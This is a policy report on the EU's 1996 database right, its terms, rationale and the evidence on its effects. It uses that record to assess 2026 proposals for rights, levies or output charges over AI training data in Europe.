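# What the EU database right's record predicts about regional rights over AI training data

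## What the 1996 database right grants and why the EU created it

The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996) created the database right, a property right in the contents of databases. Lawyers also call it the sui generis right, from the Latin for "of its own kind". Member states had until the start of 1998 to write the directive into their national law. The right belongs to the database maker, the person or firm that took the initiative and the risk of investing in the database. For fifteen years, the maker can stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part of the contents, even if they are bare facts such as addresses or prices.

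No other major economy had such a right in 1996, and no treaty required other countries to grant one. It is therefore a regional right, and a useful precedent for anyone who now wants regional rights over AI training data. Europe has had the right for about three decades and the United States has never had it, so economists and lawyers have been able to compare the two.

### Protection before 1996

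Copyright protects expression, and a list of facts contains very little of it. British and Irish courts nevertheless held that the labour and expense of compiling a list were enough to earn it copyright, a doctrine known as "sweat of the brow". *Exploring European Union Copyright Policy Through the Lens of the Database Directive* (Bitton, 2008) cites an English case from 1959 in which a football pools promoter had used the Football League's fixture list. The judge held that the League had copyright in the list because its employees had put skill, labour and time into preparing it.

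Most continental countries had a stricter test for copyright. In Germany, for example, copyright generally protected a compilation only if its selection and arrangement showed enough intellectual creativity. This disadvantaged the databases that customers value most. Grosheide (2002), in *Database Protection*, observed that the more complete a database is, the less creative choice it contains for copyright to protect. Many of these states also had unfair competition laws that gave compilers a remedy against wholesale copying, but a claimant had to prove misconduct, and showing that a rival's product contained the data was not enough. The Nordic countries had a "catalogue rule" against reproducing long lists and tables, even if they were unoriginal. In Denmark this protection lasted ten years, or fifteen in some circumstances.

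Two rulings in early 1991 unsettled the picture. The first came from the Dutch Supreme Court in January. A Mr Romme had copied the 230,000 keywords of the Van Dale dictionary into an electronic database for crossword enthusiasts, and the court held that such a collection was only factual data unless the selection expressed its maker's personal views. (A lower court later found that it did, so the publisher won in the end.)

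The second was the US Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, in March. Feist had copied listings from Rural's telephone directory. The Court held that an alphabetical list of names lacks even the small amount of creativity that copyright requires, and that a later compiler may take the facts and publish a competing work. *Protection for databases* (Beunen, 2007) recounts that American courts had until then granted copyright on a low threshold of skill, labour and money, much as British courts did. After *Feist*, an American publisher who wanted to keep others from copying its listings had to rely on other means, such as contracts and technical barriers. The American baseline for the rest of this report is therefore an industry without copyright in factual listings from 1991, whereas the European industry gained a new right in them from 1998.

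### The terms of the right

The directive covers any systematically arranged collection of independent works, data or other materials whose items users can access individually, on paper or on a computer. It gives these collections two layers of protection.

The first layer of protection is copyright, which under Article 3 applies where the selection or arrangement of the contents is "the author's own intellectual creation", a test close to the continental standard. It does not extend to the contents themselves, which the second layer, the database right, does cover. According to Grosheide, a rival must copy the structure to infringe the copyright and the contents to infringe the database right. A database can have both kinds of protection, but many commercially important ones get only the database right. The European Commission's *Staff working document and executive summary on the evaluation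 of the Directive* (2018) gives compilations of legal cases, advertisement listings and databases of scientific publications as examples.

To hold the database right, a maker must show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The investment can be money, time, effort or energy. Subcontractors do not count as makers because they do not carry the investment risk. The directive does not put a figure on "substantial", and in 2004 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the kinds of investment that qualify.

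The maker can then prevent extraction and re-utilisation. Extraction means transferring all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium by any means, even temporarily. Re-utilisation means making all or a substantial part available to the public, whether through copies, rental or online transmission. Under the directive's recitals, the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law, the right applies against any user who causes significant detriment to the investment, not only competitors.

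Infringement usually depends on whether the part taken is substantial in quantity or quality, and the Directive sets no percentage threshold. A lawful user of a published database may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and Article 15 voids any contract term to the contrary. However, Article 7(5) forbids repeatedly and systematically taking insubstantial parts where this conflicts with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's legitimate interests.

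The fifteen years start on the 1 January after the maker completes the database, or on the 1 January after publication if the maker publishes it within that period. A database finished in 1998 and published in 2000 would therefore have been protected until the start of 2016. But a substantial change to the contents brings a new term if it amounts to a substantial new investment, and small additions and deletions can add up to such a change. According to recital 55, even a substantial check of the existing contents can qualify. Thomas Arden warned in a 1992 commentary on the draft law, *European Commission Proposes New Law for Protection of Databases*, that a constantly revised database could be protected perpetually unless courts went through the data to work out which of it was old.

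Member states may allow exceptions, and the directive offers them only three:

- extraction for private purposes from a non-electronic database;
- extraction to illustrate teaching or scientific research, if the user names the source and the purpose is non-commercial;
- extraction or re-utilisation for public security or for an administrative or judicial procedure.

All of the exceptions are optional, so a country could adopt none, but it cannot add others. The copyright half of the directive lets states keep other exceptions that their national law traditionally allowed, but the database right has no equivalent provision, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018). As a result, nobody can rely on a private-use exception to copy a substantial part of an electronic database.

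The right arises when the maker completes the database, without registration or a fee. This saves makers money but creates difficulties for everyone else, because no public list shows which databases are protected or when their terms began. The maker must prove the date of completion and any new investment that would renew the term, but outsiders have little information about either beforehand.

Under Article 11, a database's maker or rightholder must be a national of a member state or habitually live in the EU. A company qualifies if it was formed under a member state's law and has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. If it has only its registered office there, its operations must also have a genuine and ongoing link with a member state's economy. The Council, where member states' governments sit, can extend the right by agreement to databases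 made elsewhere, on a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. Recital 56 requires that the foreign country offer comparable protection to European databases. This reciprocity requirement departs from national treatment, the usual principle in copyright treaties, under which a country gives foreigners the same protection as its own citizens. American publishers objected to the requirement from the start.

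### A restaurant directory

Suppose a firm in Lyon spends two years telephoning restaurants and publishes a directory of 10,000 of them, sorted by town and then alphabetically, with addresses, opening hours and prices. The firm probably has no copyright in the directory, because listing every restaurant in the obvious order takes little creative choice. But it very likely has the database right, because it invested heavily in obtaining and checking the entries.

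A rival copies 8,000 of the directory's 10,000 entries, sorts them by cuisine and puts them online. Copying the entries is extraction, publishing them is re-utilisation, and 80% of the directory is almost certainly a substantial part. Rearranging the entries is no defence. Recital 38 describes the risk that someone could copy and rearrange a database without infringing copyright.

If the rival instead copies 30 entries, or 0.3% of the directory, the firm will normally have no claim. The word "qualitatively" leaves some room for argument. If those entries include laboratory tests for allergens that took up a third of the budget, a court might well treat them as a substantial part. Article 7(5) addresses conduct such as running a script that collects 30 entries a day, which would copy the whole directory in 334 days.

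The rival can also legally collect the data by telephoning the 10,000 restaurants. The right does not cover the facts themselves, so a second directory with identical entries does not infringe it if its maker gathered them independently. Defenders of the right rely heavily on this point, with some justification, but the option of independent collection helps much less where the data has only one source.

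If the maker is instead a Chicago firm with no European establishment, the Lyon rival can copy all 10,000 entries without infringing the database right. If the maker is the Lyon firm and someone copies and sells the entries in Chicago, the European right does not apply either, because of territoriality, the rule that a country's intellectual property law governs only acts on its own territory. American law applies there, and under *Feist* anyone may copy and sell the listings.

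### The Commission's reasons in 1992

In a 1987 paper, the Commission noted that Europe lagged far behind the United States in producing databases, and in 1988 it consulted on what legal protection they should have. At a hearing in 1990, rightholders overwhelmingly wanted copyright, and nobody argued for a new kind of right. After the two rulings of 1991, the Commission cited *Feist* directly in its 1992 proposal and warned that electronic databases might fall outside copyright however much skill and money had gone into them. It could hardly extend the British doctrine across the continent, because countries with a high originality threshold would not have accepted it, and a separate right avoided that dispute.

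The Commission based its economic argument on market shares. It put the European share of the world's accessible online databases at about one quarter, against 56% for the United States. Within Europe, it estimated that Britain held half of the market for online database services. Britain was also the large member state that protected compilers' labour, and the Commission concluded that stronger protection brings more databases. The final directive repeats this reasoning in its recitals, which describe databases as costly to make and cheap to copy, cite a "very great imbalance" in investment between the Community and the largest producing countries, and state that investment in modern information systems "will not take place" in the Community without a stable and uniform regime of protection.

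This evidence was thin. Britain had its doctrine, but it also had the English language, and business customers everywhere wanted databases in English. Bitton quotes a lawyer who in 1994 blamed Europe's weakness on fragmented language markets, a shortage of CD-ROM drives and very expensive telecommunications at least as much as on any gap in the law. She also argues that nobody demonstrated a piracy problem during the drafting, or even raised the question. The American figure is ambiguous too. The US industry had built its lead while its courts still rewarded labour, which fits the Commission's theory, but it had also started earlier in computing and networks. *Feist* would help to separate these explanations, because if legal protection was what mattered, the American industry should have lost ground once it no longer had any.

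The right expanded between the first proposal in 1992 and the directive in 1996. The proposal covered only electronic databases with uncopyrighted contents, applied only to commercial copying and lasted ten years. It also included a compulsory licence, which would have required makers to license data on fair terms if it was not available from any other source. Parliament asked for a fifteen-year term, which the directive adopted. The European Parliament's *Legal protection of databases* records that the Council extended the directive to databases in any form. The final text dropped the compulsory licence, leaving an exclusive right, which lets the holder forbid a use or license it at whatever price they can get. Instead, Article 16 requires the Commission to report every three years on whether the right has led to abuse of a dominant position, and to propose changes if necessary, including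 compulsory licences. The Commission has carried out two full evaluations, in 2005 and 2018.

The European Commission has set out three aims that the 1996 directive had from the beginning. The first was to remove differences between national laws that hindered trade in databases. The second was to stimulate investment in databases within the EU, particularly to close the gap with the United States, and the Commission expected this to come mainly from the new right. The third was to balance the interests of database makers and users, since lawmakers recognised that an extra layer of property might restrict access to data. The right has to be judged against all three aims, which conflict because a stronger right may do more for investment but will almost certainly do less for users.

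AI training has revived the question. Developers train their models on copies of enormous collections of text, images and data. The directive can cover a collection such as a news archive or a legal database, and copying a substantial part of one is extraction. EU lawmakers dealt with some of this in 2019. The exceptions in the current consolidated text, the European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), now refer to that year's copyright directive, whose Article 4 contains the text and data mining exception. It allows anyone to copy material they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the rightholder has opted out by reserving the use. Many publishers and artists want more than an opt-out and are asking for a training-data right. This could be an exclusive right to forbid training without a licence, or a remuneration right, which is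 a right to be paid for a use the holder cannot forbid. Their argument is close to the one the Commission made in 1992, that the material is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, and that people will stop investing in it without protection. Many of the firms that would have to pay are again American.

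## The case for a new regional right over AI training data

### The exception and its opt-out

The EU's present rule for AI training is the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. Commercial developers can rely on it without asking or paying anyone, and it covers both copyright and the database right. An AI developer that scrapes the Lyon firm's restaurant directory for training extracts a substantial part of its contents. The firm could once have forbidden this, but now it can object only if it reserved its rights beforehand.

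An opt-out (a reservation of rights) for material on the open web should be machine-readable. Many websites use robots.txt, a small file listing the pages that automated crawlers should not fetch. A developer who wants to train on reserved material needs the rightholder's authorisation, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

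The EU's Court of Justice has not yet settled whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training involves copying and whether the exception applies. Advocate General Szpunar gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) reports that he considered both questions inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The Court may therefore leave the point open.

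Rightholders complain above all that the opt-out does not lead to payment. A photographer in Porto with 2,000 pictures on her own website, for example, can either let developers copy them for free or opt out. If she opts out, a law-abiding developer will skip her site and still pay nothing, because 2,000 pictures make no noticeable difference to a model trained on billions. Very few individuals have work that a developer wants enough to negotiate for.

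The opt-out also has practical faults. A robots.txt file applies to one website, so it doesn't cover copies of her pictures on other sites, or anything a crawler has already collected. She may never find out whether a developer respected the opt-out, since the published summaries list only the 10% of web domains that the developer scraped most, with a lower threshold for small firms.

People with opposed interests agree about these faults, which makes the complaint more credible. *Key Issues* (2026), from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of the same name, lists the lack of an agreed standard for opt-outs and the disregard of existing tools such as robots.txt as problems. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, called the opt-out "unworkable in practice" and added in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe* that copyrighted works keep spreading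 online whatever the law says. After the French outlet Mediapart accused Mistral of training on *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*, the company told AFP that it respects opt-outs, but that people have posted such popular books in so many places that it is difficult to exclude them completely.

### What the proposals would do

The European Parliament wants rightholders to be able to refuse the use of their work for AI training. Its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) passed on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Parliament's record of the procedure. The resolution does not oblige the Commission to propose anything. Under Parliament's plan, existing holders of copyright and related rights would have an exclusive right over training. Those who agreed to training would negotiate a price, either individually or through voluntary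 collective licences for each sector. The EU's Intellectual Property Office would keep the list of refusals and support the licensing process.

Most of the European Parliament's proposal is existing copyright with much stronger enforcement. EU copyright law would apply to any generative model supplied in the EU, wherever it was trained, and a model whose developer had not respected copyright could not be sold there. This is a market-access trigger, a duty that arises when a model is supplied in a region rather than when it is trained. Parliament also wants an itemised list of the protected works in the training data. If a developer did not fully meet its transparency duties, a court would presume that it had used the claimant's work unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer that lost would also pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs.

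The press would get somewhat more. Parliament wants to require publishers' express consent before a chatbot uses their articles to answer questions, which happens after training. It also asked the Commission to consider making AI providers compensate news outlets whose traffic and revenue they demonstrably divert. For past training, Parliament asked the Commission to examine immediate payment until the reforms take effect, but it opposed any global licence that developers could buy for a flat fee.

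Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, objected that this plan has no mechanism for producing the payments it promises. In *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing*, it accepted the goal of paying creators but said Parliament had mistaken a market failure for a legal gap. The photographer in Porto has the same problem under Parliament's scheme. She could refuse more effectively, but developers would still have little reason to buy from her. She might do better through a collective licence, if enough photographers joined and refused together.

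The Commission has been more cautious. In May 2026 it published a call for evidence on a "targeted initiative". Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon* quotes the objective as improving the creative sectors' competitiveness and facilitating innovation. The call mentions better information for rightholders about the use of their content, and mediation or arbitration to help the parties agree on licences. In its July reply to Parliament, the Commission added that it was finishing a study of a registry of opt-outs. The registry would recognise a work by its digital fingerprint, which might catch copies on other people's websites. These measures would make the present system work better, but none would by itself give anyone a new claim to payment.

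A targeted consultation followed from 29 September to 3 November 2026. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* lists four subjects: the use of copyright material in AI, piracy of live events, the pay of performers and music producers, and copyright in scientific research. The questionnaire, the Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a page on licensing and enforcement for generative AI and another on AI imitations of performers. Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules* reports that the Commission is also considering reciprocity for payments on recorded music. The database right also involves reciprocity.

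Mistral proposed a levy instead of a right. Mensch made the case in the *Financial Times* in March 2026, and Mistral set out the terms in its policy playbook for Europe. Every commercial provider that places a model on the European market, or puts one into service there, would pay a share of its revenue. The money would go to a central European fund that invests in new content and supports the cultural sector. In return, providers would not be liable for training on material accessible on the web. Mistral told AFP it had in mind a levy of 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue.

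The scheme would give authors neither a right nor a claim on the fund. The liability shield would also make opt-outs largely ineffective against training on the open web, although Mistral wants licensing deals to continue and to expand beyond training. Mistral has an interest in the scheme because the shield would remove its legal risk and foreign competitors would have to pay the same rate.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on 10 November 2026, builds on Mistral's idea but gives creators a legal claim to payment. Any company that commercially supplies access, on the EU market, to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single EU fund, wherever the company is based or the model was trained. Rightholders could no longer use the Article 4 opt-out to stop training on publicly available content.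 Instead, they would get a remuneration right that they could not sign away and could exercise only through collecting societies, which gather and distribute fees for many rightholders.

Most of the fund would go to creators and rightholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media would receive a fixed share, since developers train on their collections too. The duty would not apply to research, and it would apply to open-source models only once someone supplies them commercially. Rightholders who don't want their work used for training could put it behind a paywall or another access control and license it from there. The photographer would have to choose between a small payment and taking her portfolio off the open web.

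Open Future has not settled the percentage, the shares, or the boundary for open models. It consulted Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own. Creative Commons also wants a levy, to finance a general fund for the open information ecosystem, but opposes attaching a remuneration right to the levy.

The German government wants AI providers to pay for output rather than for training. They would pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work, even if no particular work is recognisable in the output. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, reports the justice minister Stefanie Hubig's reasoning that EU law governs generation in the EU wherever the developer trained the model. A payment on output would also spare claimants from proving that a developer had trained on their work,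 which they can usually do only when the model reproduces something recognisable. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* notes that the legal scholar Martin Senftleben had already proposed a payment on AI output.

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, collecting societies would distribute royalties to rightholders who allow unrestricted training, while those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. The government has not decided how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition. Strictly, the fee is a charge on output rather than a right over training data, but it addresses the same grievance and would pay many of the same people.

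| Proposal | Who gets the money | Can they refuse training? | What triggers the duty | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Existing rightholders | Yes | Supplying a generative model or system in the EU | Rightholders, or collective licensing bodies |
| Mistral AI | The cultural sector, through grants or investment | Not for material accessible on the web | Placing a model on the European market or putting it into service there | A central European fund |
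| Open Future | Rightholders and public knowledge institutions | Only by restricting access | Commercial supply of model access in the EU | One EU fund, paying creators through collecting societies |
| German government | Rightholders | Yes, by opting out | Generating competing content in the EU | Collecting societies, or rightholders who negotiate alone |

The Commission had not proposed legislation by early December 2026, though MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) gave early 2027 as a possible date. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported on 17 November that eleven governments were pressing for legislation. Three days later, when culture ministers met in Brussels, Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) put the number at fifteen, including France, Poland and Spain. On 3 December,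 Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen were calling for rules that oblige AI companies to pay creators.

### The argument, premise by premise

The proponents differ over the design, but their case for acting at the European level comes down to four premises:

1. AI developers profit from creative work without paying for it, so creative work is underfunded or soon will be.
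2. Payments from developers would sustain it.
3. A clear rule would help European AI developers, who now work under legal uncertainty.
4. The EU market is large enough that foreign developers would comply rather than leave.

Parliament relies mostly on premises 1 and 2, and Mistral on premise 3. All the schemes need premise 4, because most of the money would have to come from companies based elsewhere.

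**Underfunding.** This premise largely repeats the Commission's 1992 argument about cheap copying, but the harm occurs differently. In 1992 the Commission worried about rivals selling the same listings to the same customers. An AI developer usually sells a different product, a system that can produce unlimited articles, pictures and songs, which compete with the people whose work the system was trained on. Parliament warned that creators may give up as a result and that the quality of online content may fall. That would hurt AI developers too, because they need good human material for training.

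The evidence has a gap much like the one in 1992. Parliament's resolution gives the size of the creative sector, about 8 million jobs and 4% of the EU's value added, but no figure for the income it has lost to AI. The unpaid copying is better documented now than piracy of databases was then. For example, the American developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. But large-scale copying alone does not show that less creative work is being made.

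The argument that payment would sustain creation resembles the Commission's expectation in 1992 that a legal right would lead to investment. The Commission relied on an exclusive right, which database makers would have to turn into income through sales and licensing. Parliament's plan works in the same way. The levy schemes differ from the database right because they would transfer money from developers to creators whether or not anyone negotiated a licence.

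The fund would probably raise little per person. Suppose, for illustration, that providers earn €20 billion a year from AI models in Europe and pay Mistral's rate of 1.0 to 1.5%. The fund would receive €200 million to €300 million a year, or €25 to €37.50 each if divided equally among 8 million people. To reach €1,000 each, European AI revenue would have to be between €530 billion and €800 billion. A fund would presumably concentrate its spending and could do some good that way, but at these rates it would not replace a lost career. Someone who takes premise 2 seriously should probably want a much higher rate.

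Proponents also disagree over whether anyone can price a work. Parliament insists that payment should reflect the value of the content and come from good-faith negotiation. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* argues that this cannot work for training, because there is no practical way to trace one photograph's contribution to the weights of a model trained on billions of items. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, do not scale to modern datasets. When a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question, however, the link between source and answer is often visible, and most known licensing deals cover this kind of use. This account of the economics seems right to me, so I would say that licensing suits retrieval and a levy suits training.

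**Legal certainty.** The 1996 directive promised a "stable and uniform" regime for those who held the database right. Proponents of the new right also promise certainty, but Mistral wants it for those who use the material. Mistral argues that American and Chinese developers train at home under permissive copyright rules, partly on European works, while European developers face a mix of opt-outs and national laws that discourages investment. A levy would apply equally to everyone who sells in Europe, and the liability shield would most benefit companies that train there.

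The coalition is unusual because it includes a company asking for a charge that it would have to pay. The contrast with America may be overstated, however, given the size of Anthropic's settlement. The certainty would also require rightholders to give up the power to refuse use of their work. Parliament will not accept that, so the proposals that offer developers the most are furthest from its position.

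The fourth premise, about the size of the market, is mostly new. In 1996 the EU tried to influence other countries through reciprocity, and an American publisher that did not care about protection in Europe could ignore it. Under a market-access trigger, an American developer has to pay to sell to a market of more than 450 million people. Parliament would go further and exclude models that do not comply.

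A charge on European revenue is also easier to enforce than a ban on unlicensed training, because the authorities need to know only what the company earned in Europe, not what it copied abroad. The early signs for other kinds of duty are poor. The Kluwer Copyright Blog observed in May 2026 that the AI Act's copyright duties had so far had little practical effect on developers outside the EU, although the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Whether EU copyright law applies to training abroad at all is a separate legal question.

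### What database makers said for the 1996 right

Supporters of a training-data right can also point to database makers who defended the database right to the Commission. One of their two main reasons was that it protects them against third parties whom contracts do not bind. Suppose the Lyon firm sells its directory only to subscribers who promise not to copy it, and a subscriber passes the file to a friend, who publishes it. The firm can sue the subscriber for breach of contract, but the friend never signed one. The database right lets the firm act against the friend as well, and against anyone who scrapes a public website without agreeing to its terms.

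This reason has some force for AI, because training data often passes between several people before a developer uses it. One person posts a pirated book, another collects it into a dataset, and a developer downloads the dataset without dealing with the author. But authors are better placed than the Lyon firm was before 1998, because copyright already binds people who never signed a contract. They lack a way to discover who copied their work and a way around the text and data mining exception. Parliament's presumption of use and the levies both address these problems, but a new exclusive right alone would not.

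The other reason was legal clarity. Makers had faced different rules from one country to the next, and they valued having one right across the EU. Developers and publishers could reasonably hope for the same benefit from a single EU rule on training. But the makers held the right, so it is not surprising that they liked it. Their support shows that the right was useful to them, but not whether they built more databases because of it or what burden it placed on everyone else.

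## The case that the database right is a warning

When the Commission evaluated the database right in 2005, it asked database makers for their opinion of it. The legal scholar James Boyle, in *An Evidence-Free Zone* (2008), compared this to setting farm policy by asking French farmers how they feel about their subsidies. He wanted to know whether the right had led anyone to build a database that would not otherwise exist, and what burdens it had placed on everyone else.

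### The burden of proof

Boyle treats Europe and the United States, which were at a similar level of development, as a natural experiment. He argues that if the right worked, the European industry should have sped up while the American one languished, the right's main beneficiaries should be producing databases they would not otherwise have produced, and the right should be helping later innovators more than it hinders them. He judged the answers on these three points to be either strongly negative or extremely doubtful, partly because European database production had fallen back to its earlier level by 2004.

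Boyle also argues that lawmakers should refuse to create a new intellectual property right when nobody has good evidence about whether it is needed. Such a right is a state-backed monopoly that stops other people from copying and competing, so whoever asks for one should have to show that existing protection is inadequate. He calls this presumption second-best because he would much rather have the evidence. He is not against intellectual property in general, and before 1996 he had written that there was a respectable economic case for protecting data and that someone should research it. His complaint is that Europe created the right without that research, like a regulator approving a drug based on anecdotes.

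### When a right adds something

The sceptics accept the Commission's point that cheap copying can leave some worthwhile databases unbuilt. But a right against copying raises makers' expected revenue from every database, including those that somebody would have built anyway.

To illustrate with invented numbers, three databases each cost 100 to build, and each has 10 companies and 20 students as possible customers. Each maker has to charge everyone the same price. Without the right, the threat of copying holds the price down to what a student will pay. With the right, the maker picks whichever price brings in the most money.

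| Invented database | Worth to each company | Worth to each student | Revenue without the right | Revenue with the right | Does anyone build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant directory | 15 | 4 | 120 | 150 | Yes, either way |
| Allergen tests | 12 | 2 | 60 | 120 | Only with the right |
| Closed restaurants | 6 | 1 | 30 | 60 | No, either way |

A maker builds a database only if it expects to earn at least 100, so the right adds a database only if revenue would be below 100 without the right and at least 100 with it. Only the allergen database meets both conditions. It is worth 120 to the companies and costs 100 to build, so society gains 20.

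The restaurant directory would have existed without the right. The right lets its maker raise the price from 4 to 15, and the students stop buying. The companies pay 110 more in total, which is a transfer to the maker, not a loss to society. But the students lose access to something worth 80 to them, and nobody gains that 80. With these numbers, the right has to bring about four new allergen databases to make up for the loss from each restaurant directory.

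The ratio would change with other numbers and depends heavily on the assumption of a single price. If the maker could charge companies 15 and students 4, the students would keep their access and the loss would disappear. In *Raw Knowledge*, a 1999 background paper for the US National Research Council, Maurer accepts that a dependable legal right might lead to this kind of pricing. Owners who rely on secrecy tend to sell only to their richest customers, because every extra customer might leak the data. With a legal right, they might offer academics a lower price. He doubts that this would work in biotechnology, where a few firms paid millions for access and the temptation to cheat would be too strong.

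The example also leaves out people who build new databases from old ones. Maurer found that virtually all scientific databases began this way. The *Table of Isotopes*, a nuclear reference work from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, descends from about half a dozen earlier databases. If every earlier owner can demand payment, each later database costs more to make.

Licensing can solve part of this problem. If a new guide will cost 100 and bring in 115, a sensible owner asks for less than 15, because a project that never happens earns the owner no fee. This doesn't work when the new database is free, as many scientific ones are, because there is no revenue to share. A government could pay the fee instead, but Maurer thought governments often find such purchases politically difficult.

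### How American makers earned money without the right

The crucial number is how much a database would earn without the right, and the sceptics argue that this is usually much more than the simple theory suggests. Boyle's main example is Westlaw, the legal research service. American federal court decisions have no copyright, and competitors copied them from West's products along with the page numbers that lawyers need for citations. West claimed copyright in the order of the cases, which the page numbers revealed. HyperLaw, a competitor, challenged this claim in court and won in 1998. Under the simple theory, West's business should then have collapsed, but Westlaw continued to thrive and HyperLaw went out of business.

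West had passwords, contracts and download limits. It also linked the free court decisions to copyrighted treatises and articles, which a rival could not simply copy. Thomson, West's owner, reported a profit margin of over 26% for its legal and regulatory division in early 2004, and its rival LexisNexis made 22.8% in 2003. The owners of West and LexisNexis were the main American campaigners for a database right.

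Maurer looked at a random sample of 100 databases sold on CD-ROM and found similar defences. Publishers updated 73 of them every quarter or every year, so copiers would usually be selling old editions. Nearly half consisted of text, images or multimedia, almost all of which was already in copyright. He concluded that most investment in databases goes into updates and improvements, and that publishers may recoup it within a year or so. If so, a database right is likely to encourage the creation of only large databases that can't be built from earlier ones, and he did not know whether any such projects existed.

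Maurer reported that his interviews and research found no commercial publisher that had dropped a project for lack of legal protection. This slightly overstates the case, because the same paper reports that Elsevier's non-scientific divisions had sometimes decided against new databases for that reason. Elsevier's parent company wanted the right, so its account deserves less weight. On the other hand, interviews with established publishers would miss anyone who was deterred from entering the business.

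These defences also have drawbacks. The commercial publisher of the *Table of Isotopes* insisted on yearly updates, extra graphics and additional software to deter copiers, and the Berkeley group would probably have preferred to spend more of that effort on the data. Maurer thought such distortions were mild in most of science, but they mean that access is not free even without a database right, and a fair comparison has to include them.

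### Data with only one source

The freedom to collect the same facts independently does limit prices where the market is large enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a directory brings in 400 and a rival could build its own for 100. The rival would take in 200 if it won half the market, so it has good reason to enter, and the first maker has good reason to keep its price down. In a market worth only 150, half is 75, so the rival stays out. Maurer suspected that the sciences contain many such small markets, but he had only suggestive evidence.

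A rival cannot collect football fixtures independently, because the league decides who plays when and the rival can only copy its list. Telephone numbers are similar, because the telephone company assigns them. The owner of such data can charge as much as customers will pay.

The incentive argument is also weakest here. A league has to set its dates to play its matches, so it would make the list even if the list earned nothing. A right over the list therefore adds no new database and creates a monopoly with no check on the price, which does as much harm as in the restaurant directory example.

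Boyle relies here on a 2001 article in *Science* by Maurer, Bernt Hugenholtz and Harlan Onsrud. According to Boyle, they found that most lawsuits under the directive concerned databases that would have existed anyway, such as telephone numbers, television schedules and concert times. Lawsuits are not a fair sample of all databases, since copying is most tempting where others can't collect the data themselves, but they do show where owners found the right most useful. The EU's Court of Justice excluded much of this data from the right in 2004, several years after the directive took effect.

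Some data has a single source only because no one is likely to fund collecting it a second time. In principle, anyone could measure a day's rainfall across a continent or map its geology. The *Science* article raised the worry that private publishers might gain control of such collections.

### What the sceptics would have done instead

Maurer, Hugenholtz and Onsrud thought the best course was for Europe to admit that the directive was unnecessary and repeal it. They doubted that this was politically possible, so they also suggested repairs:

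- Every member state could adopt all the exceptions that the directive allows, although these would not let scientists republish what they extract.
- Courts could refuse protection to data that a business produces as a by-product of something else.
- Owners of single-source data could have to license it to competitors on fair terms, as the Commission had proposed in 1992.
- The right could apply only where unrestrained copying would threaten a product's existence.

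The last of these would turn a property right into a rule against unfair competition. Reichman and Samuelson (1997), in *Intellectual Property Rights in Data?*, had already argued for something similar from a different starting point. They agreed that database makers needed new legal protection, because makers of information goods often lack the time to recoup their investment before others copy their products. But they objected to an exclusive right, which they thought was far stronger than the problem required and likely to harm research and eliminate competition in products built on existing data.

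They preferred what lawyers call a liability rule. Under a property rule, nobody may use the thing without the owner's permission, whereas a liability rule lets others use it on certain conditions and requires them to pay if they cause certain kinds of harm. One version would have courts weigh how much the user took, how much each side had invested, how close their markets were and how quickly the user reached the market. A rival that copied the Lyon firm's restaurant directory and sold it to the same customers a week later would probably lose, but a university that used the entries to study why restaurants close probably would not.

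Reichman and Samuelson preferred an automatic licence. Anyone could use a database by paying a fee from a standard schedule set by an industry collecting society, and the parties could negotiate different terms. Maurer was wary of this because a fee set by a committee would be too low for some databases, which would discourage investment, and too high for others, which would discourage use. A society with the power to set prices might also become a cartel.

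If lawmakers wanted an exclusive right, Maurer thought it should last much less than 15 years. He argued that very few American firms make investments that take that long to pay off, and that protection for an update need not last much longer than the time until the next one, perhaps a year or two. He also raised the possibility of a defence for copiers who invest substantially in improving what they take.

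### The forecast for a training-data right

The model does not address generative AI, but it can be applied to it. The works that developers have trained on so far already exist, so a training-data right would restrict their use without encouraging anyone to make them.

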